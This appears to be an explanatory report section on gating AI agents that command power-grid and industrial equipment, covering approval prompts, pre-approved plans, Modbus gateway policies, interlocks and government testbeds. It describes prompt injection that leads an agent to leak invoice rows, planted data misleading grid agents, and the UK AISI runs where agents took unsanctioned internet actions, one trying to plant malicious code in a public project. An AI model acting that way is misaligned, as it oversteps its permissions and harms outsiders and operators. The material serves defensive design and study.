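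Better prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a prompt that shows only this step looks harmless. The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions:

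| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt amounted to a notice to the reviewer that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful request a day. Even so, with the best prompt they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewing the utility's 300 requests would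 take two and three-quarter hours at that prompt's median time per request.

A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of how well she is reviewing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although how often they found defects varied substantially.

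### Plans approved in advance

One way to reduce the number of requests is to have people approve a whole plan. NIST mentions that AI companies are working on approved "flight plans" for agents, which could help reduce consent fatigue. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) shows what such a plan might look like to a traveller who needs a new flight. The plan lists the steps in order, including the new flight, a message to the hotel and an email with the new itinerary. The traveller can proceed, edit the plan or handle it herself.

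For Tuesday's outage, the operator might see this:

1. Read the telemetry and continue only if the parallel line is in service.
2. Open breaker 12 once, between 10:00 and 10:30 p.m.
3. Read the telemetry again and continue only if the line shows no voltage.
4. Send the contractor the fixed notice that the line is isolated.

Her approval fixes the commands, their arguments and order, the number of times each may run, the conditions and the time limit. The measurements can vary, as long as they meet the conditions. The gateway keeps track of the current step and permits a call without asking again only if

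the call matches the next step, its conditions hold, the plan has not expired and no rule denies the call.

An approved plan can therefore turn "ask" into "permit", but it can't override "deny".

Suppose breaker 12 sticks and the agent tries to open breaker 14 instead. That call doesn't match any step in the plan, so the gateway suspends the plan and treats the call as a new request. It must also hold step 4, because the line is still live. The operator needs to see which steps have run, what went wrong and what the agent now proposes. A plan should specify a safe place to stop after each step, in case no one can approve a new plan quickly.

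Plans reduce the number of requests more than they reduce the work. If each plan covers six of the utility's referred commands, 300 requests become 50 plans. At five minutes each, the plans still take more than four hours to review.

People seem to look at plans more critically than at permission prompts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. But they may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they noticed a danger.

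In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Involving people in the plan and its execution helped to correct flawed plans and errors. However, plausible plans could mislead people into trusting an agent that was wrong, and in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. A well-written plan can still specify the wrong breaker, so the operator should check it against the state of the grid.

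### Review afterwards

After the outage, a supervisor checking what the agent did should use the gateway's log instead of the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with their recorded actions in thousands of real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions are probably harmless, since a useful summary doesn't list every file the agent opened. More seriously, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

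The researchers measure departure from a plan as

divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

If the utility's agent skipped the second telemetry reading, it would complete three of the four planned steps and the divergence would be 0.25. But if it completed all four steps and also opened breaker 14, the divergence would be zero, because this formula doesn't count additional actions. The supervisor therefore has to check separately for commands that were not in the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measure unplanned types of action separately.

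### An urgent request at night

At 2:10 a.m. a transformer is overheating, and the agent proposes to open breaker 12 to take load off it. The policy returns "ask", but the operator has gone home ill and only a security guard is in the building.

The gateway shouldn't permit the command just because nobody answers, since an attacker could then wait for a night when nobody does. The guard can click "approve", but he has neither the knowledge nor the authority to decide. Letting the agent declare an emergency would allow it to decide when it needs approval, which the joint guidance rules out.

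Coding agents usually refuse in this situation. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, when Claude Code runs unattended in its manual mode, it denies calls that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance. A programmer may lose a night's work as a result, but at the utility, refusing can cause damage because the transformer keeps heating up.

AWS recommends giving reviewers a defined time window and arranging escalation paths in case the main reviewer is unavailable. The utility's gateway could proceed as follows:

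1. At 2:10 it holds the command and alerts the operator on duty.
2. At 2:12 it calls an on-call engineer, who has authority over the breaker and can see the telemetry from home.
3. At 2:15 it calls a qualified operator in a neighbouring control room.
4. At 2:20 it denies the command and raises an alarm. The agent can still read telemetry and send messages to the operator.

If the engineer wakes at 2:40 and approves the old request, the gateway should reject her approval and show her a new request with current readings, because the parallel line may have failed in the meantime.

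The utility can also prepare for such a night with a contingency plan that its engineers approve during the day. The plan might let the agent open breaker 12 once if the transformer's sensor reports a dangerous temperature, the parallel line is in service, no crew is on the line, and none of the three approvers has answered. The engineers thus decide in advance when the agent may act without asking. But the plan covers only emergencies they foresaw, and an attacker who could falsify the sensor reading and block the calls could get the breaker opened.

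If no plan covers the situation, the command stays denied. A utility that can't accept this risk needs a second qualified person on the night shift.

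## Commands to physical equipment

After someone approves opening breaker 12, the command travels from the gateway to the breaker through operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that monitor and operate physical equipment. Engineers designed much of this technology for closed networks in which they trusted every machine, so some controllers carry out any well-formed command, whoever sends it.

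### From the tool call to the breaker

At the utility, operate_breaker(12, open) takes effect in five steps:

1. The gateway passes the approved command to the supervisory software, which operators use to watch and control the whole grid.
2. The supervisory software looks up which controller operates breaker 12 and sends it a message in an industrial protocol.
3. The controller, a small rugged computer in the substation, stores the new value in its memory.
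4. The controller's program runs in a short cycle that repeats many times a second. It reads the sensors, calculates what should happen and sets the controller's outputs.
5. One output energizes the breaker's actuator, the mechanism that pulls the contacts apart.

The controller's reply in step 3 doesn't prove that the breaker moved. *PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing the security of real controllers, notes that a valid write may be irrelevant to the process, overwritten by the control program, or too weak to sustain a physical effect. The gateway should therefore read the breaker's actual position before it lets the agent tell the contractor that the line is isolated.

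The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 shows what can happen when operators have no direct reading of a valve's position. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the electrical signal to open it had ended. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

### Why a Modbus device obeys any sender

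Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is still common in pumps, meters and heating systems. Power companies more often use other protocols for breakers, but Modbus is the simplest example of the problem. A Modbus device has numbered registers, which hold numbers, and numbered coils, which are on or off. Each message contains a function code that specifies the operation. Code 3 reads registers, code 5 switches one coil and code 6 writes one register.

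Suppose coil 12 of device 7 operates breaker 12, and "off" opens it. Over an ordinary network, the complete message consists of twelve bytes:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | 00 01 | A number for matching the reply to the request |
| Protocol | 00 00 | Modbus |
| Length | 00 06 | Six more bytes follow |
| Unit | 07 | Device 7 |
| Function code | 05 | Switch one coil |
| Address | 00 0C | Coil 12 |
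| Value | 00 00 | Off |

The message identifies the recipient but has no field for a sender, a password or a signature, so device 7 can't apply a rule such as "only the operator may open this breaker". Some devices accept connections only from listed network addresses, but an address identifies a machine and not the person or agent using it. Someone on the same network may also be able to fake an address.

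A secure version of Modbus, published in 2018, adds encryption and certificates that can include the sender's role. Older devices don't support it, and utilities keep such devices for decades. Until utilities replace them, the gateway has to enforce any rule about who may command them, and the network has to block every other route to them.

### A gateway policy by code, device and value

Suppose the utility gives its agent one more command, set_fan_speed(transformer, percent), for the fans that cool a transformer. The agent's share of the gateway's policy might look like this:

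| Function code | Device | Address | Value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any substation controller | Measurement registers | – | permit |
| 5 | Device 7 | Coil 12 (breaker 12) | Off (open) | ask |
| 5 | Device 7 | Coil 12 (breaker 12) | On (close) | deny |
| 6 | Device 9 | Register 40 (fan speed) | 30% to 100% | permit |
| Any other request | | | | deny |

The last row matters because Modbus codes 15 and 16 also write, setting several coils or registers at once. A policy that restricted only codes 5 and 6 would not stop a message with code 15 from switching breaker 12.

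The gateway should build the Modbus message from the agent's tool call and never accept raw bytes. It needs an accurate list of what each register means on each device, because register 40 might control a fan on one device and an alarm limit on another. Units can also cause mistakes. If device 9 counts in tenths of a percent, a limit of "30 to 100" on the raw number would hold the fans at or below 10% of full speed.

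A range doesn't limit how often a value changes. An agent that switched the fans between 30% and 100% every second would stay within the table's limits but wear out the motors, so the utility should also set a minimum time between changes.

### Zones, conduits and roles

The policy is useless if the agent can connect to device 7 directly. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial systems, addresses this with zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. The utility could set up four zones:

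- The agent's zone contains the agent and its sandbox. Its only conduit towards the equipment leads to the gateway.
- The control-center zone contains the gateway and the supervisory software.
- Each substation zone contains controllers such as devices 7 and 9. They accept connections only from the control center.
- The safety zone contains equipment that shuts down dangerous processes. It can send its status out, but no conduit lets commands in from the other zones.

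Any compromised machine in a substation zone can still send Modbus commands to the controllers. The standards therefore let an owner choose a target security level for each zone, from protection against accidents to protection against well-resourced attackers.

IEC 62351, a series of security standards for power systems, adds authentication to several protocols that utilities use for breakers. It also defines roles, such as a viewer who can read values and an operator who can issue control commands. The utility could make its agent a viewer in every substation, but to let it open breaker 12, the utility would have to give it a role that includes control. The standard allows an owner to limit a role to an area. The role doesn't cover the value, the time or the state of the line, so the gateway still has to check these.

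### The same command in two states

Nothing in the policy table depends on what is happening on the grid. Suppose breaker 12 carries 40 megawatts and the parallel line 70, and the parallel line can carry 100. If opening the breaker moves all of its load to that line, the line will have to carry 110 megawatts and may overheat. At night, when the loads are 20 and 50 megawatts, the same command is harmless. The utility can add a condition for opening:

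parallel line in service, and load on breaker 12 + load on parallel line ≤ rating of parallel line

If the condition fails, the gateway denies the command without asking anyone.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, show why a filter that reads only the command's text can't do this. Consider one command in two states, where the right answer is "allow" in the first and "deny" in the second. The filter receives the same text both times. If it answers "allow" with probability q, the expected number of correct answers is

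q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, the same as for a coin toss. A better model doesn't change the sum.

The researchers wrote 15 such pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. For example, a request to set a machine to 100 revolutions per minute is safe when the light beam guarding the machine is clear, but not when someone has interrupted the beam. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly in both states.

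| Pairs answered correctly, out of 15 | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three pairs answered correctly without the state were due to random variation between calls. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the text, Mistral Small denied every command and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right in 17. Their scores differed only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

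A small program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right because the same rules defined the correct answers. The models are small and the researchers ran nothing on real or simulated machines, so the last column is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The limit on text-only filters applies to those models too. Taukoor and colleagues also tried two commercial-style safety filters without giving them any state information. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

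### Old and false readings

A rule that depends on the state of the equipment can permit a harmful command if the gateway's reading of that state is out of date. Suppose the gateway reads at 10:00:00 that the parallel line is in service, the line fails at 10:00:03, and the gateway opens breaker 12 at 10:00:08. The district loses power even though every rule permitted the command. The gateway should therefore refuse readings older than a set limit and read the state again immediately before it sends the command.

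Classic Modbus replies don't include the time of measurement, which makes it difficult to tell whether a reading is current. If a sensor's cable breaks, a device that collects readings may keep sending the gateway the last value it received. One remedy is a counter that the controller increases with each new measurement. If the counter stops, the value is out of date. Even when the reading is current, the equipment's state can change while the command is in transit. A check inside the controller, run in the same cycle as the output, leaves the least time for such a change.

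When a command's effects are more complicated, a gateway can try it on a simulation first. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) calculates how power would flow through a copy of the grid after each proposed command. It blocks commands that would cut off part of the network, overload a line or generator, or disconnect too many customers. Rafy tested it on a standard model grid with 14 connection points, using a random source in place of a misled agent. The source proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A format check let through all 421, a filter for suspicious text let through 210, and the simulation let through none.

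The zero acceptance rate shows that the software applied its rules correctly, because Rafy used the same simulation to decide which commands were unsafe. When the actual loads differed from the measured loads by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. The utility could therefore improve safety more by checking its line ratings than by refining its rules.

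An attacker might falsify the readings. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies a grid with many solar installations, where an operator decides whether some of them may export more power. Extra export raises the voltage, which must stay at or below 105% of its nominal value. If the agent and the gate both rely on readings from the solar equipment, false readings mislead both, so their agreement does not show that the extra export is safe.

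Xia's gate therefore also consults customers' electricity meters, which report through a separate channel. It approves only if

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit + small tolerance

at several chosen points. Suppose the solar equipment's false data put the voltage at 103.6%, and the export would add 0.9 points. The ordinary gate expects 104.5% and approves. The meter shows 104.4%, so the new gate expects 105.3% and, with a tolerance below 0.3 points, refuses. If the grid records themselves may be wrong, the gate can first release a quarter or half of the requested power and compare the actual rise with the prediction.

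In simulations with 1,654 requests close to the limit, a gate with standard checks for bad data approved 95% of the unsafe requests under a stealthy attack. Xia's gate approved 3.1%, but it also refused 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Attacks designed against Xia's gate still got 20% of the unsafe requests through after Xia had closed one weakness. Using separate meters is a considerable improvement, but it loses some solar power and doesn't make the gate reliable enough to be the only protection.

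### Interlocks and safety systems

In industrial plants, the last layer of protection is separate from the command system. An interlock is a rule in the controller or the wiring that blocks an operation in an unsafe state, such as starting a machine while its door is open. A safety system automatically brings a dangerous process to a safe state. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, so that one fault doesn't disable both the normal controls and the protection.

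The utility's protection relays work this way. If a tree falls on a line, a relay measures the surge of current and opens the breaker within a fraction of a second. It acts without input from the agent, the gateway or the operator, all of which would be too slow. If the agent closes the breaker while the fault remains, the relay opens it again.

An agent can't override a safety system it can't reach. But modern relays and safety controllers are programmable, and whoever can change their settings can disable them. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to interfere with a petrochemical plant's safety controllers. The utility should therefore block outside commands to its safety zone and let engineers change settings only on site, with a physical key switch. Neither the agent nor its gateway should have a password for a relay.

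A safety system covers only the hazards its designers chose. A protective relay guards a line against excessive current, but it does not account for which customers the line supplies. No relay would stop an agent from opening a working breaker, even though doing so could cut power to a hospital.

### When refusing a command causes harm

Default deny assumes that a refused command leaves things as they were. This fails when the process itself is getting worse, as with the overheating transformer. Suppose the utility's power station has a steam boiler with a safe limit of 10 bar. The pressure stands at 9.2 bar and rises by 0.2 bar a minute, and the agent proposes to open a relief valve. The time left is

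(10 − 9.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4 minutes

At night, the utility takes ten minutes to work through its list of approvers for an urgent request. If nobody answers in the first four minutes, "ask" has the same effect as "deny", and the boiler may burst.

Permitting every such request isn't safe either. The steam might scald a worker, and an attacker could shut down the station by having the agent open the valve. The decision depends on how the two mistakes compare. If f is the share of requests that are unnecessary, permitting them does less harm on average when

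f × harm of a needless opening < (1 − f) × extra harm of a wrongful refusal

Suppose that opening a boiler's relief valve unnecessarily costs $20,000 and a burst boiler costs $2 million. Allowing an AI agent's requests to open the valve is then better than denying them by default, unless more than 99% of the requests are unnecessary.

Now suppose the boiler also has a spring-loaded valve that steam pushes open at a set pressure, without any command, and that fails once in a hundred times. A wrongful refusal then leads to a burst boiler only when the valve fails, so its average extra harm falls from $2 million to $20,000. Refusing becomes the better choice when more than half of the requests are unnecessary. This calculation is crude, since it leaves out the value of lives and an attacker can raise f at will. But it shows that an independent safety device makes the harm from wrongful refusals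 low enough to justify default deny.

The gateway can also apply different rules to opening and closing the valve. The agent might be allowed to open it without approval when two separate sensors show more than 9 bar, but need the operator's approval to close it. If the operator doesn't answer, the agent gains no extra authority, and the station's own controller can still protect the boiler by opening the valve at 9.5 bar, based on its own sensors.

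Which direction is safe depends on the process:

| Equipment | Usual safe state | Reason | When it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel valve of a boiler | Closed | Stops the heating | Hospitals may need the heat or power |
| Cooling-water valve | Open | Removes heat | A leak may flood electrical equipment |
| Breaker on a damaged line | Open | Removes the voltage | The line may be a district's last supply |
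| Breaker on a healthy line | As it is | Customers keep their power | A crew may be about to start work |
| Relief valve on a steam boiler | Open above a set pressure | Prevents a burst | Someone may be standing at the outlet |
| Relief valve on a tank of toxic gas | Open only to a treatment system | Prevents a burst without poisoning anyone | The treatment system may be out of service |

General advice about agents can be wrong for an industrial plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an uncertain agent stop by default and refer the matter to a person. They wrote most of their guidance for office systems, where this default works well. But an agent that regulates cooling has to hand control to something else before it stops.

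### What the agencies recommend for OT

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 3, 2025), nine agencies from seven countries say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. People remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly.

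The agencies do not forbid AI in control altogether. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In their overview of a plant's levels, predictive models work close to the equipment, while language models and agents typically work in the business network on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners also recommend that owners:

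- push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection into it
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- log the AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines
- train staff to check the system's output against other sensors, and to keep the skills for running the plant by hand
- add the ways in which the AI system can fail to their safety procedures

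The principles are voluntary. They don't set out in detail how to separate AI from safety systems, and they leave each sector to define its own safe states.

Guidance from 2026 mostly concerns the networks around the equipment. In April, CISA and four other US departments and agencies released a guide to applying "zero trust" to operational technology. Zero trust means verifying every user and device, even inside a network. The agencies' priorities include zones, conduits and access control, according to Jamison's (2026) *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*. In October, the NSA gave similar advice for defense and national security systems, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

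CISA's CI Fortify initiative, released on May 5, calls on operators to practice manual operation and plan to run "for weeks to months while isolated" from the internet and their suppliers, according to POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*. An agent whose model runs in a supplier's data center would be unavailable during that time, so operators can't let any essential function depend on it.

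North American power companies must also follow grid security rules. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a federal staff report on the 2026 audits of compliance with these rules. The auditors found that some systems, including AI tools, had capabilities that the companies' reviews had not assessed. At the utility, a software update might give an assistant approved for reading telemetry the ability to send commands. Default deny would block those commands until someone reviewed them.

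### Trials of agents in industrial control

Most published trials use simulations or small laboratory equipment, according to *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), an agent set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan disturbed one of them. A second agent checked that each power setting lay between 0 and 0.3 watts. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a test in a physical greenhouse that compared a model working from its prompt alone with versions that could query a database or use predictions. Hofmann and colleagues let a language model change settings on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the machine, according to Taukoor and colleagues.

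*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a more detailed test on a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling it. Every five minutes, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purity targets for the two products. An ordinary controller regulated the column, so the model never operated a valve.

Before each change to the column's target, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits. If the simulation broke any limit, the gate refused the change and the column kept running under the last accepted target.

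Rosenthal compared the agent without the gate to a conventional predictive controller by measuring how much deviation from the desired purity each accumulated. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal conditions, the agent's deviation was about 36% of the controller's at the upper end of the confidence interval. When the column only had to absorb a disturbance, the agent's deviation was about ten times the controller's. Tests with a second model confirmed the poor result for disturbances but not the good one for new targets.

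The gate limited the damage when the agent drifted from the required purity. In the worst cases, it reduced the deviation from about 11.5 to 0.77. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs, but a prompt can't guarantee the same result in other situations.

The gate also blocked a well-behaved operating point that the column could have used, because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. This caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions in the main series. Rosenthal concludes that engineers have to design the targets, limits and gate together. The utility would have the same problem if it planned to load a line to exactly the rating at which its gateway refuses commands.

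### Advising or acting

One argument for limiting agents to advice is that models make errors. Another is that responsibility remains clear when a person operates the breaker. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) takes this approach with a model that proposes which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to prevent wildfires. The proposals are in a form that operators and existing software can check, and the model is meant to assist the control room rather than replace its tools.

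An operator who trusts the agent's advice can issue commands that the gateway would refuse from the agent, so the advice needs checking too. *ADMITBench* (2026) proposes a common format for testing whether an industrial recommendation is admissible, but so far it covers only two example plants.

The opposing view is that agents can act if engineers limit what their actions can do. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, note that when a plant's automatic procedures don't cover a fault, operators have to combine alarms, diagrams and instructions under pressure, and may have to shut the plant down if they don't find a way to keep it running. In their framework, a language model proposes a recovery and a separate program or simulation checks it before it is carried out. *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds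 a safe fallback for when no proposal passes in time.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, favors a narrower role for language models in safety-critical systems. The model adjusts settings, within explicit bounds, on a controller that engineers have already certified, and the controller keeps its guarantees. The survey rates this as the best compromise between guarantees and capability, but notes that researchers have hardly analyzed how stable a system remains when a language model changes its targets or operating mode.

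Xia's experiments partly support both sides. Agents running on Claude models often checked suspicious data against the meters without being told to, but a planted note or a wrong record led them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced gate blocked nearly all of these requests. When the agents could call the gate as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Requiring them to call it didn't reduce violations further, because the remaining violations were due to the gate's own mistakes.

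The choice can vary by command. At the utility, the agent can reasonably set the transformer's fans itself, because temperatures change slowly, the range excludes dangerous speeds in normal conditions, and the fan controller can switch to full speed automatically if the oil gets too hot. But a wrong opening of breaker 12 takes effect at once, and no safety system prevents it. The agent should only advise on that breaker, at least until tests on realistic equipment show how often its proposals and the gateway's readings are wrong at the same time. Such tests are planned for the US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed.

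## Permissions in government testbeds

A testbed is a copy or simulation of a working system on which people can run tests without affecting the real one. The utility's testbed might combine simulated lines and breakers with a few real controllers and the same gateway that guards the control room. The utility could use it in two ways:

- To test an agent, it keeps the permissions fixed and observes what the agent does within them, such as whether its switching orders are correct.
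- To test the permissions, it sends the gateway a mixture of legitimate commands and commands that the policy should refuse, and checks the answers.

A short script is often better than an agent for issuing the commands in a permissions test, because a well-behaved agent may never try to close breaker 12 while a crew is on the line. If nobody tries, the test doesn't show whether the rule against it works.

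### Wide permissions for ability, narrow ones for containment

Testing an agent's abilities requires wide permissions. If the agent can't trace a fault because the policy blocked its view of three substations, the failure is due to the policy and shows little about the model. But the agent can misuse any permission it holds during the test, so containing it requires narrow permissions.

In a fully simulated grid, the utility can let the agent act freely and still protect real systems by drawing two boundaries. The inner boundary is part of the experiment, so the agent might be free to operate every simulated breaker. The outer boundary separates the testbed from everything real, and nobody loosens it to get a better result. This arrangement becomes difficult when the agent needs something the simulation can't supply. The usual example is internet access, which agents use to find tools and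 documentation.

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which permissions the agent had, because a model that fails to hack a system without internet access might succeed with it. According to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), in July 2026 the US administration finalized voluntary tests of how well leading American models can hack computer systems. The administration had not publicly explained the methods or the metrics.

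### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker is a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed it as an extension of Mjölnir, an earlier AI testbed at the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced it on July 16 and named utilities, grid operators and equipment suppliers among its intended users.

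The department's reason for building it is that an agent's performance depends on at least six components: the model, the system instructions, the user's prompts, the guidance on skills, the available tools and the target environment. Ordinary benchmarks change only the model. Stormbreaker offers two other methods:

- **Configuration transfer** changes one or more components, keeps the rest fixed and measures the effect.
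- **Limit discovery** makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

The department reported no test results in its announcement and didn't list a permission policy among the components. Both methods would still suit such a policy. The rest of this account of Stormbreaker applies them to the utility's policy, with invented numbers.

For configuration transfer, the utility could run 100 tasks with the same prompts, tools and simulated grid, first without the policy and then with it. Repeating this with a second model might give these results:

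| Configuration | Harmful openings attempted | Harmful openings carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no policy | 12 | 12 | 80 |
| Model A, policy | 12 | 1 | 74 |
| Model B, no policy | 3 | 3 | 84 |
| Model B, policy | 3 | 0 | 79 |

Model B causes little harm even without the policy, because it rarely attempts harm. With the policy, the gateway let through 1 of 12 attempts by model A and none of 3 by model B. Three attempts are far too few to conclude that the policy works better with model B. The utility should therefore replay model A's 12 attempts directly against the gateway and add more like them, whichever model it plans to buy.

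Changing one component at a time keeps the number of tests manageable. With three settings for each of the six components and for the policy, the utility would need

1 + (7 × 2) = 15 configurations

to try each alternative setting once against a baseline. Trying every combination would take 3⁷ = 2,187. But the smaller set can miss faults that appear only in combination. An urgent prompt may do no harm while the agent has only narrow commands, and a general shell may do no harm while the agent has no reason to hurry. With both, the agent might use the shell to get around the gateway. Stormbreaker lets users change several components together, so the utility could add the combinations that worry its engineers most.

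Limit discovery works best on a policy when only one quantity changes to make the test harder. Suppose the utility increases the age of the gateway's reading of the parallel line from one second to five, then to 30 and then to 300. Each time, the parallel line fails just after the reading, and a script sends a request to open breaker 12. The test finds the age at which the gateway first accepts a reading that is no longer true.

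Results are less clear-cut when an agent takes part, because its behaviour varies from run to run. If harm occurs in 5% of runs at some level of difficulty, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and the utility would wrongly move on to the next level. It also needs a second series in which legitimate work becomes more unusual, for instance an outage with substitute equipment and then one with a substitute crew as well. A policy that survives every attack may fail early in that series by blocking the work.

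### NIST's demonstration project

NIST is considering a project that would use commercially available products to test identity and permission controls for agents. NIST (2026) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on February 5 and accepted comments until April 2. NIST asked how organizations use agents, which standards and technologies they rely on, how to keep records that prevent anyone from later denying an agent's actions, and how to guard against prompt injection. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, and they helped shape the ten tenets that NIST published in October.

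NIST plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings. It would then publish a practice guide with example implementations, architectures, build details and lessons from the laboratory work. In September, NIST outlined a demonstration with agents in software development and operations, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the chief executive of a security company.

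As of November 2026, the work is at an early stage. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" and describes a "potential" project whose scope, feasibility and value remain open. NIST has released a summary of the comments on the concept paper and now accepts feedback continuously. A draft project description is still to come.

The utility would benefit most from proof that products from different vendors work together. For example, one vendor's gateway might have to read the sponsor's identity from a token that another vendor's server issued. But a working demonstration wouldn't show how often a harmful command gets through. To measure that, NIST would have to attack the systems it builds and publish the counts.

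### The UK institute's runs with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test in July 2026 without a narrow outer boundary. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

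AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none broke out of its sandbox. The access was meant partly to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and partly to let agents download tools. Downloading requires permission to fetch files, but the agents could also publish text, create accounts and contact strangers, and these extra permissions were harmful. The testbed lacked a rule limiting whom agents could contact, with everyone outside the exercise blocked by default.

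AISI also had no component that could have enforced such a rule during a run. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the first of the actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI adds that it hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use.

AISI's figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
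|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All models** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

The rate of about 8% (10 of 122) doesn't show how often agents misbehave in general, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to prevent misuse for hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still took unsanctioned actions.

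The 122 runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort, so the usual margin of error for 122 separate trials doesn't apply. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The figure also can't measure how well permissions work, because the agents had no rule on recipients.

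In the runs, two advanced models that were given an open connection and a hard task sometimes used the connection against outsiders without being asked. That is enough reason for a utility to restrict the connection, even if the true rate of this behavior is far below 8%.

AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and new monitoring will be able to block actions while a test runs. AISI will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On October 1, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

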